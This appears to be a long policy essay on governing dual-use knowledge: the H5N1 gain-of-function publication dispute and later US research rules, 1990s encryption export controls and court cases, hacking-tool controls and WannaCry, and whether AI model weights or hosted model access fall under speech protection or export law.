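The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, probably from birds (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). It did not spread from person to person, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so.

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the bird flu virus so that it passed between ferrets, the usual substitute for people in influenza research. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* notes that Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison had reached a similar result, and that the US government had funded both projects. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, Fouchier called his experiment "stupid"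 and the virus probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make. He had sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which had earlier drawn the government's attention to DNA orders, reviewed both papers that autumn. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding the results of a publicly funded project after submission. In December the board voted unanimously that the journals should publish the papers only without the details needed to repeat the experiments, though it had no legal power over either journal. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* gives the board's main reason, that the benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of birds did not justify the risk of misuse. The board wanted selected researchers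 and health officials to receive the full versions.

In January 2012 the two lead scientists and 37 colleagues agreed to stop all work that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They still defended the research as safe and important. They meant the pause to last 60 days, but it lasted a year.

*One Study, Two Paths* reports that 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication after a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February. The US government then asked the board to look at revised versions of the papers. On 30 March the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some corrections.

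### Why the board changed its mind

The majority in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) concluded that the revised papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research in the near term. The mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread between ferrets through the air. New, unpublished evidence about how H5N1 was evolving in nature also persuaded members that knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines. And they feared that countries where the virus was common would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be hiding information those countries needed.

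The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data suggested that the altered virus was as harmful as the natural one. They also thought his paper would be directly useful to an attacker. They doubted the benefits because H5N1 might evolve differently in nature, so officials watching for the laboratory mutations could miss the ones that mattered. Existing surveillance, they thought, was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

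Kawaoka told Scientific American, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that the researchers had been able to explain how few changes separated the viruses then circulating from one that could spread between ferrets. This was a good argument for better monitoring but a weak one for publication, because an attacker would also need to make only a few changes.

A more practical reason was that nobody could find a way to carry out the original advice. Board member Ken Berns said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international system for sending the withheld details to people who needed them, and that no agency was willing to run one. The board asked the government to create such a system quickly, because it expected more findings that only some people should see. Without this kind of managed access, the board had to choose between giving the details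 to everyone or to almost no one.

The Dutch government had more power over Fouchier than the American board did. It told him that sending his manuscript to an American journal counted as exporting technology for a controlled virus, which required a licence under European Union rules. Fouchier replied that the rules exempted basic research, and at first said he would publish without a licence. He then applied under protest and received one in late April 2012. *Nature* put Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. In 2013 a Dutch court agreed with the government that Fouchier had needed the licence. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 because he already had the licence, so the legal question remains open.

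### For and against withholding

By the time the board first advised redaction, Fouchier had described his result in public, and editors and officials had the drafts. Defenders of publication could reasonably say that the secret was out. As with the atomic bomb, the most important fact was that the thing could be done, and both teams had used well-known techniques. But this argument is stronger for publishing the result than for publishing the methods. Only a few dozen people had the confidential drafts, while anyone could read a published paper, and a trained virologist who already knows that something is possible may still save months by reading how to do it.

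Defenders did need the data, but it is less clear how much of it they needed. A laboratory that sequences viruses from sick poultry can use a list of worrying mutations but has no obvious use for the full procedure that produced them. The board's first proposal would have given the procedure to researchers who did need it. The case for full publication therefore depends heavily on Berns's point that there was no channel for sharing it with only those researchers. Delaying publication briefly, as security researchers do with software flaws, would achieve less here because the remedy is a vaccine that takes years to develop.

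On the other side, publication can't be undone. The board's majority asked whether the data would be dangerous in the near term. For amateurs, the answer in 2012 was probably no, since repeating the work took a well-equipped laboratory and a lot of tacit knowledge. But the paper stays available while skills and tools spread, so in the expected-attacks model the number of people able to use it, N, can keep growing long after publication. Judging a permanent release by who could use it at the time therefore underestimates the risk. This objection has become stronger since 2012, because AI models can now explain a technical paper to readers who could not have followed it before.

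The other objection is that most of the people at risk have not consented. In most research, the people who run the largest risks work in the laboratory and have chosen to be there. A pandemic caused by this research would kill people in every country, most of whom had never heard of the experiment, while the scientists and journals got the credit. Publishing only part of a paper does not answer this objection, because the virus could still escape from the laboratory that made it. If the objection is sound, it supports deciding whether to allow an experiment before anyone does it.

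### Review before funding

The US government moved in that direction before the two papers appeared. A policy issued in March 2012 required funding agencies to examine proposals that involved any of 15 dangerous agents and could have any of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. Epstein, a researcher at RAND, notes that the policy would have covered both ferret experiments.

In 2013 the health department (HHS) added a stricter framework for H5N1, which became the model for later rules. Officials above the funding agency had to approve a project, partly because a funder is not a neutral judge of its own programme. Researchers also had to show that the virus they wanted to make could evolve naturally. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important of the framework's seven criteria. If a virus could never evolve naturally, studying it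 does little to prepare for a pandemic, and an outbreak would most likely start in the laboratory.

In *H5N1*, Ehrlich (2014) wrote that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research. In 2014, several American government laboratories had embarrassing accidents. Staff shipped live anthrax that they believed was dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild bird flu culture with H5N1. None of these accidents involved enhanced viruses, but they made assurances about safety harder to believe. One group of scientists, the Cambridge Working Group, called for a halt to the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks and benefits objectively. Another, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that the work was safe and essential and that its benefits were hard to predict.

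The risk is difficult to measure because nobody has enough experience of escaped viruses causing pandemics to settle a hundredfold disagreement about the odds. To use invented numbers, suppose that an escaped virus would kill ten million people. If a laboratory doing this work has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting such a pandemic each year, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, which few experiments could justify. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected toll is one death a year, and a modest improvement in vaccines would outweigh it.

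In October 2014 the White House paused funding for gain-of-function research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause lasted three years at HHS. In January 2017 the White House published guidance that covered any project likely to create a pathogen that would both spread uncontrollably and cause serious disease in people, instead of relying on a list of viruses. HHS put the guidance into practice that December and was the only department ever to do so.

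HHS reviewed four proposals in the next seven years. It approved two after changes, paid only for the safer parts of another, and rejected the fourth. Epstein finds so few reviews hard to reconcile with a survey of biosafety professionals, in which 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the research escaped review.

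The definition also caused a famous quarrel. NIH had funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses, and had decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 policy applied. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that this was gain-of-function research, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute responsible, insisted it was not. Epstein thinks Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it only for work that required the special review. NIH has argued that these viruses were too genetically different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have produced it, and there is still no definitive evidence about where that virus came from.

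A new policy in May 2024 merged the separate rules. Epstein's main criticism is that it dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle, so a large enough promised benefit might justify making a virus that would never arise in nature. Like all its predecessors, the policy covered only government-funded research.

### From review to a ban

The 2024 policy never really got started. On 5 May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to replace it. The same order told the office to rewrite the rules on DNA orders. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear which rules applied in the meantime. NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). The deadline passed in September with no new policy, and Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky virus research.

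The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), forbids federal funding for dangerous projects, which earlier policies allowed if they passed a review. It applies to any biological agent and lists seven outcomes, including making the agent more harmful or transmissible, changing which species it infects, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct agent. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it aims at one of these outcomes or has a substantial risk of producing one, and if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences".

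The procedure works roughly as follows.

1. Before applying for money, the lead scientist states in writing whether the project could meet the definition.
2. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the institution weigh the risks and benefits. If an agency wants to fund the project, they also write a plan to keep it from crossing the line.
3. A single independent body for the whole government reviews the project, normally within 90 days, and recommends whether to fund it. It may also audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists declared harmless.
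4. If the work unexpectedly meets the definition later, the scientist stops at once and tells the agency within 24 hours. A violation can cost an institution federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The ban leaves more room for judgment than it appears to. Many harmless experiments change which cells a virus infects, so whether the ban covers a project depends almost entirely on what counts as a significant consequence for society. A footnote adds that reviewers should consider a project's possible contribution to medicines and vaccines, so they still have to weigh risks against benefits when they decide whether it meets the definition. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, said in a report republished by Huxiu that the policy might turn out either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thought it would frighten people away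 from infectious disease research. An officer of the American Society for Microbiology said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

In late 2026 the policy is in force but not fully in operation. It gave agencies 90 days to set up the review body. One passage gave them 120 days to issue guidance to institutions, a deadline that passed on 17 November, apparently without the guidance. Another passage allows 180 days, until January 2027. The suspensions of 2025 continue until both the guidance and the review body exist.

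The policy does very little about publication. It suggests that journals consider a stricter review for such papers, but it does not create the channel for sharing sensitive results that the board wanted in 2012. Private research remains outside the ban, although an institution that takes federal money has to report its privately funded gain-of-function work. The policy would not stop one person working at home. It affects individuals indirectly, by preventing experiments whose methods they could otherwise read.

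### Reviewing an experiment after it is over

The board had poor options in 2011 because the experiments were already finished. Both projects had passed earlier reviews and fitted the research priorities of the WHO and national governments, as *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* shows. Reviewers had asked whether the work was useful and safe to carry out, but nobody had asked what would happen if it succeeded. NSABB wrote that such questions should be raised early in a project, well before there is a manuscript.

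However, reviewers know less before the work is done. Scientists objected to rules about what they could "reasonably anticipate", arguing that nobody can know an experiment's result in advance. Epstein answers that it makes no sense to finish a project to learn whether it should have begun. A partial solution is to set a stopping point. NIH required the Wuhan researchers to stop and report if a combined virus grew more than ten times as well as the original, and the 24-hour rule of 2026 serves the same purpose.

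Checks before an AI model's release avoid only part of this problem. Like the board reviewing the ferret papers, a developer testing a finished model is judging work that has already been done. The dangerous ability, if there is one, already exists. Thieves can copy the model, employees may be using it, and the company has spent a great deal of money that it can recover only by selling access.

The developer has better options, though. It can test what the finished model does, whereas the board had to guess what readers might do with a paper. If it hosts the model, it can give some users more access than others, as the board wanted to do but could not, and it can tighten the limits later. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five possible cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*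 (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. A journal cannot cut off such readers. But Anthropic also reported that such users routinely get round its access controls, and a company that releases an open-weight model gives up all control over who uses it, as a journal does when it publishes a paper.

To act earlier, a developer could test partly trained versions of a model and stop if one passed a set limit, much as NIH did with viral growth, or leave some pathogen data out of the training material. The July policy requires neither. It bans purely computational biology only if a foreign entity of concern is involved, and the White House will instead set up a group to monitor AI in the field, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported.

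Bettelheim and Owens describe growing calls for the US government to review new AI models itself, instead of relying on voluntary consultations with the companies. The argument for moving virus research reviews above the funding agency in 2013 applies more strongly to AI, because an AI company has far more money at stake in its own product than a funding agency has in one grant.

### Asilomar in 2026

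On 8 and 9 April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in California, brought more than 100 people to Asilomar to discuss how AI may affect nuclear and biological weapons. They came from universities, think tanks, governments, the national laboratories and the AI industry, according to *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026). The meeting started what its organisers call the Asilomar Process, a continuing effort to work out practical safeguards.

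Its first product was a set of seven principles, published in June as *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). Several concern states, such as the rule that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Under the fourth, which is the most relevant to individuals, developers should assess new abilities before release, consider whether these lower the practical barriers to using weapons, and support stronger oversight as the risks grow. The required check still comes after training.

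The 2026 meeting had different powers from the 1975 Asilomar conference that its name recalls. The biologists in 1975 were agreeing on limits for their own laboratories, and had already paused some of the work. Specialists in weapons and conflict convened the 2026 meeting, and its secretariat adopted the principles based on the discussions, so the principles do not bind the companies that attended. The principles do cover deliberate misuse, which the 1975 organisers left out.

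Herzog and colleagues want a standing forum where developers and outside security experts would decide which new abilities need limits. They argue that companies usually notice a dangerous ability first, but need weapons experts to judge how serious it is. That is a sensible division of work. However, NIH could withhold grants from a laboratory that ignored its guidelines, while the forum would have no comparable power over an AI company unless a government gave it one.

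## Export rules on encryption and hacking tools

A reader of the bird flu papers would still have needed a laboratory, but anyone with a copy of a program can usually run it and make more copies for free. In the 1990s the US government tried to control encryption software under its weapons export laws, and by 2000 it had largely given up. Later attempts to control hacking tools ran into some of the same problems.

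### Why encryption counted as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies, and the State Department kept it on the US Munitions List along with guns and missiles. Exporters needed a government licence for anything on the list. A department official, quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), said the spread of encryption would help foreign targets hide information from American intelligence, and also mentioned terrorists and drug smugglers.

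According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), senior intelligence officials accepted that eavesdropping would become harder in the long run, and wanted the controls to delay this. The controls also let the government monitor the industry, because a company that wanted to sell encryption abroad had to show officials how its product worked.

From 1992 companies could export mass-market software fairly freely if its keys were no longer than 40 bits (binary digits). An eavesdropper who tries every 40-bit key has to test

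$$2^{40} \approx 1.1 \text{ trillion}$$

possibilities, and each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley, Ian Goldberg, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 ordinary workstations. Governments could presumably do it much faster.

Americans could use any encryption they liked within the country, but a programmer who wanted to share strong encryption with foreigners had to apply to the State Department. The department could take as long as it wished and refuse on very general grounds, and no court could review its decision. "Export" included giving the software to a foreigner inside the United States, or putting it online where foreigners could reach it. The ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley* recounts that Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor, worried that he might not be allowed to admit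 foreign students to his class on computers and the law.

The rules also treated paper and disks differently. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked whether he could export a cryptography textbook and a floppy disk containing the source code printed in the book. New America's *Doomed to Repeat History?* (2015), a history by advocates of encryption, reports that the State Department cleared the book and restricted the disk.

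### Phil Zimmermann and PGP

Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, was a free program for encrypting email and files. It gave each user a public key and a private key. Anyone could encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key could decrypt it, so people who had never met could write to each other in secret. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, missed five mortgage payments while writing it.

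In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2001) recounts that on 5 June 1991 he sent the program to two friends to upload. One put it on a network used by peace activists around the world. The other posted it to Usenet, an early system of internet discussion groups, with the label "US only". The label was only advisory, though Zimmermann believed it controlled where the posting went. Volunteers in many countries were soon improving the program, and the second version came out in September 1992 in about ten languages.

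US Customs began investigating soon afterwards. Exporting such software without a licence carried a sentence of up to 51 months in prison, Arthur reported in *The Independent*. Some police officers were angry for other reasons. A Sacramento detective quoted in *Zimmermann’s PGP* (1993) called Zimmermann irresponsible and accused him of protecting criminals.

After a three-year investigation, prosecutors announced on 11 January 1996 that they would charge nobody over the 1991 posting of PGP. They gave no reasons and warned against reading the decision as a change of policy (IEEE, *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*, 1996). Zimmermann had always said that he did not put PGP on the internet himself, which may have made the case hard to prove. The prosecutor William Keane told reporters that the law had not changed, and that anyone planning to put encryption online had "better check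 with the State Department first" (The Irish Times, *Zimmermann case dropped*).

By then PGP was available all over the world. In 1997 its supporters legally exported a later version by printing the source code as a set of books, which the rules did not cover, and scanning the pages in Europe.

Meanwhile, the White House had announced a compromise in April 1993, the Clipper Chip. It would give telephone users strong encryption, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and hand over the halves when the police had legal authority to listen. New America reports that only two of 320 public comments were favourable. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code the government held the keys to. In June 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, published a serious flaw in the design, and the chip was never widely adopted.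 Officials spent several more years trying to persuade companies to store keys themselves, but technical experts replied that storing keys this way would make everyone's communications less secure.

### Bernstein, Junger and the question of speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, which turn any input into a short string that is very hard to reverse. He wrote a program called Snuffle that built an encryption system around a hash function, partly to show that the distinction was absurd. The source code, the version of a program that people write and read, filled fewer than four printed pages. When he asked whether he could publish it, the State Department said he needed a licence for the code, a set of instructions in English and his academic paper. The department dropped the claim about the paper after he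 sued.

A district judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment, and later that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code was different because it could control a computer directly, but she did not think a practical use removed all protection from speech.

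Much of the opinion was about procedure. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was against national security or foreign policy, they could delay indefinitely by referring an application to the President, and courts could not review their final decision. The panel treated the licensing system as a prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication, like Judge Warren's order against *The Progressive*. But the government did not claim that Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the country, whereas it had told Warren that the article threatened grave and irreversible harm. Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow and that much software was not expressive.

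Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought that exporting encryption code was closer to conduct than to speech, because most people who want the code want to encrypt something and have no interest in any idea it might express. He added that Bernstein might still win a claim limited to his own academic work.

On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place, because the government loosened its rules. A district judge dismissed the case in 2003, after officials said they would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. The withdrawn opinion is not a precedent, though other courts have cited it.

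Junger wanted to put encryption programs on his course website, which counted as an export. In *Junger v. Daley*, decided on 4 April 2000, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. That ruling still stands. But the court also said that national security can outweigh this protection, though the government would have to show that the harms were real and that the rule would reduce them directly. The court did not decide whether the encryption rules passed this test, and sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new rules.

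The slogan "code is speech" overstates what the courts decided. One appeals court protected source code as speech but did not strike down the export controls. Another struck them down but withdrew its opinion less than five months later.

### Why the controls gave way

In late 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, which covered dual-use goods. In 1998 the government allowed exports of 56-bit products without a licence. In September 1999 it said it would remove almost all remaining limits on retail products, whatever the key length.

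The new rules, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), took effect on 14 January 2000. They let companies sell encryption of any strength to private customers in nearly every country, in most cases after a technical review. Programmers could post free source code online without review if they emailed the government the address. Companies still needed a licence to sell to many foreign governments, and they still could not sell to states that the US government accused of supporting terrorism. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) later removed the compiled, ready-to-run versions of such free programs from the export rules as well.

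The controls had stopped working on individuals years earlier because people could copy encryption software freely. Once PGP was on Usenet, nobody could recall it, and a foreigner who wanted strong encryption could get it in minutes. Foreign suppliers also weakened the controls. A George Washington University study in June 1999 found more than 500 companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries outside the United States, and the products were about as good as American ones.

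American companies were losing business as a result. They had to maintain one version of their products with strong encryption for home and another with weak encryption for abroad, or sell the weak one to everybody. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank that wanted the controls gone, projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. That range is very wide, but Congress took the complaint seriously, and 258 members of the House, a majority, sponsored a bill to relax the rules.

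The risk of losing in court may also have influenced the White House. It announced the change four months after the Ninth Circuit panel ruled against the government, and new rules made a final defeat less likely. Officials did not give this as the reason.

Encryption also protected far more people than it endangered. Banks needed it to move money, and shops to take card payments over the internet. The National Research Council's 1996 study, which included the chapter on exports, advised against any legal ban on making, selling or using encryption in the United States.

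Copying and foreign competition were obvious by the middle of the decade, but the government kept the controls for several more years, so those pressures can't fully explain why it relaxed them. The order of the concessions suggests that business need mattered most. Officials made exceptions first for banks, then for health care and online merchants, and only then for everyone, which was also the order in which it became embarrassing to deny people protection against thieves.

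### What became of the predicted harm

Encryption has obstructed some investigations, as even ITIF's *Why New Calls to Subvert Commercial Encryption Are Unjustified* (2020) accepts, but it is much harder to say how many. US courts publish annual figures on wiretaps in criminal cases. Judges authorised 3,395 in 2012, and encryption prevented investigators from reading the messages in four of those reported that year, the first such failures since the courts began collecting the figures in 2001. By 2017 there were more than 100 such failures a year. The figures exclude intelligence work and wiretaps that the police never requested because they expected to hear nothing useful.

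Officials have also exaggerated the problem. The FBI said encryption had locked it out of nearly 7,800 phones in 2017, but admitted the next year that it had counted many of them more than once. The true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Police have meanwhile gained sources of evidence that did not exist in 1991, such as location records. On the public evidence, encryption did cause harm, but the harm came later than officials had feared and was much smaller than the benefit to commerce and privacy. Intelligence agencies may have lost more, but outsiders can't check this.

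The controls also did unintended damage. In 2015 researchers found two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker trick browsers and websites into using the weak "export-grade" encryption of the 1990s. Many systems still supported it fifteen years after the rules had stopped requiring it.

### Intrusion software

The next attempt to control software targeted companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. Researchers had found products from European firms on the computers and phones of dissidents and journalists. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that agree on lists of goods to control, added items related to "intrusion software". Each member then had to write the change into its own law.

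The definition covered software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, if it also extracted or altered data, or changed how a program runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The controls applied to the systems that create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and to the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not to the software itself.

Spyware fits this definition, but so does a lot of ordinary security work. When researchers find a flaw in a program, they usually prove that it matters by writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't, generally run instructions from outside. The definition described what the software did but left out whether the owner had agreed and what the user wanted, the two facts that distinguish security work from an attack.

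In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required a licence to export hacking tools to any country except Canada. The department would normally have refused licences for tools that exploited flaws unknown to the software's maker. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences. A company with engineers of several nationalities might have needed a licence before they could discuss an attack on its network. Since export rules do not cover published material, a researcher could have legally posted an exploit publicly, but might have needed a licence to send it in confidence to the foreign company that could fix the flaw.

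The department received nearly 300 comments, most of them critical, and dropped the draft. American negotiators went back to the other members, and in December 2017 the group exempted technical knowledge shared to report a flaw or respond to an attack. It also narrowed the software rule to tools that command and control intrusion software. The United States issued its own rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. Most exports of these items need no individual licence, but many sales to governments and customers in countries that the United States distrusts require one. An exporter also needs a licence if it has reason to know that the buyer will break into systems without permission.

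Turning a reasonable aim into a US rule that security researchers could accept took more than eight years. Such rules can do some good against a company with an office, a catalogue and government customers. Italy, for example, withdrew the general export licence of the spyware firm Hacking Team in 2016. But such rules have almost no effect on a lone attacker, who can download a free tool.

### Germany's law on hacking tools

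Germany had already tried a criminal law that applied to individuals. From August 2007 it was an offence to make, obtain or pass on a computer program whose purpose was to spy on or intercept data, if this was done in preparation for such a crime. The maximum penalty was one year in prison. Parliament meant to punish criminals, but security professionals use many of the same programs, and several took their tools offline or moved their websites abroad. To illustrate this overlap, a computer magazine filed a criminal complaint against the government's own information security agency, which had linked to a password-cracking program, but prosecutors declined to act on it.

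A security company's director, a university lecturer and a computer user challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court. The court rejected their complaints in May 2009, but its reasoning gave them most of what they wanted. The court held that the law covers a program only if someone developed or modified it in order to commit such crimes, and that this intention must be outwardly visible, for instance in the program's design or marketing. A program is not covered merely because criminals could use it. A tester who obtains real malicious software to try on a client's system, with the client's consent, is not preparing a crime.

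This reading protects honest testers, but it means the law does little to keep general-purpose tools from anyone. The court made the control depend on the person's purpose rather than on the tool, and the police normally discover that purpose only after something has happened.

### Why researchers publish flaws and attack tools

By then, security researchers had worked out their own rules for disclosing flaws. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, people who found a flaw usually reported it quietly, and many software makers did nothing for months or years. Some researchers lost patience and began publishing everything immediately on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, founded in 1993. This got the software makers' attention, but attackers also read the lists.

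Most of the field eventually settled on coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, sets a deadline, and publishes when the fix is ready or the time runs out. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles such reports, adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000, and Google's research team chose 90 days in 2014. The arrangement depends on the deadline, because without one the maker has little reason to hurry.

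Many researchers also came to support publishing the attack tools. They argued that skilled criminals could already write such code, so secrecy mostly kept it from defenders. In 2003 H. D. Moore released Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made exploits. Administrators can use it to attack their own networks and check whether their security fixes worked.

The argument is weaker for unskilled criminals, who can't write their own exploits but do use Metasploit. In the expected-attacks model, an open tool raises N, the number of people able to attack, while the repairs it encourages lower s, the chance that an attack succeeds. The benefit outweighs the harm where defenders can fix flaws quickly and cheaply. A hospital that runs its scanners on old software faces the additional attackers but benefits little from the repairs.

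### WannaCry

Governments keep flaws secret for a different reason, which is to use them. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had a very effective exploit for Microsoft Windows called EternalBlue and, according to press accounts, used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft. Then the agency lost control of it. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, apparently after a warning from the NSA. A month later, a group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit.

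On 12 May someone released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread by itself between computers, encrypting files and demanding about $300 to unlock them. It reached more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments, and the government later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion. Marcus Hutchins, a young British researcher, kept the damage from being worse. He noticed within hours that the program checked for an unregistered web address, and he stopped the spread by registering it.

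The United States and Britain blamed North Korea, so an individual probably did not carry out the attack. But the leak gave everyone a tool that had required specialists at a well-funded agency to build, and ordinary criminals also used it.

Supporters of disclosure see WannaCry as proof that the NSA should have told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier, and it probably should have. But a patch had been available for two months, and the victims had not installed it. Earlier disclosure would have given them more time, though some would still have done nothing. WannaCry is stronger evidence of the danger of storing exploits. A secret exploit is safe only as long as its owner can keep it secret, and the NSA could not, despite having better security than almost any company. In November 2017 the White House published the rules agencies use to decide whether to report a flaw or keep it secret.

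### Are model weights speech?

An open-weight AI model spreads much as PGP did, because nobody can recall its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, once they are public. The US government accepted this in January 2025, when it placed the weights of the largest models under export control for the first time. *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that the rule covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and then exempted most weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May.

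If a government tried to stop publication, the old court cases would come up at once. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks they would not help the publisher much. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), he argues that the judges protected source code because programmers read it and use it to explain ideas to one another. But even an expert cannot learn anything from weights without running the model or analysing it with other software, so weights resemble compiled code, on which the Ninth Circuit panel expressed no opinion.

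Rozenshtein responds to the argument that weights are scientific data, which people also cannot read at a glance, by saying that weights are still mainly used to make a machine do something. He also borrows an objection to the *Junger* ruling from another law professor, Orin Kerr. Kerr argues that the best way to explain a padlock is to hand someone the padlock, but if that made the padlock speech, everything would be speech, because everything conveys information about itself.

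Others disagree. An article in Lawfare argues that language models themselves have a clear claim to be pure speech because of how developers make them and what they are made of. If so, courts would apply their strictest test to any restriction. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* summarises a 2026 paper that starts from the reader's right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it. The legal scholar Salib takes a position in between, arguing that the Constitution protects AI outputs less strongly, as it does loudspeakers and other aids to speech.

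Rozenshtein has the better argument about the weights themselves, because they closely resemble compiled code. His argument is less convincing for researchers who download weights to study them, and he allows that a ban might violate the rights of people who want to use a model. Whether weights count as speech might not settle a case anyway, because under *Junger* the government can restrict protected code if it proves a real harm and shows that the restriction would reduce it. If a dangerous model had not yet been released, the dispute would be about evidence of what it can do. The government would struggle to show that banning a model already on thousands of computers would reduce the harm.

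### Is using a hosted model an export?

The developer of a hosted model can refuse a request, record it or close the account, but Zimmermann could do none of this once his friends had posted PGP. The failure of the encryption controls is therefore weak evidence about what regulating a hosted service could achieve.

However, export law may be the wrong instrument. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used it to order Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two hosted models. CEPA reports that the department lifted the order after several weeks. The government's two main claims were that a model is itself a controlled item and that giving someone access to it is an export. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) described both claims as novel.

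The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second claim doubtful. Under the regulations, someone inside the United States exports technology to a foreigner by releasing it to them, but a person who chats with a model never sees its weights or code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could answer that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its replies to an enormous number of questions. But giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program doesn't count as this kind of export, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it.

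In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks export-control law fits model weights best. A control limited to weights would hardly affect the public, because ordinary users never receive them, but it would shut out the developer's own foreign engineers. He sees a possible argument that some of a model's answers are controlled "technology", for example if they help to build a tool for cyberattacks. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the government's argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a powerful model is the kind of dual-use capability they are meant to control. This is a better argument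 for Congress to change the law than for reading the current law that way.

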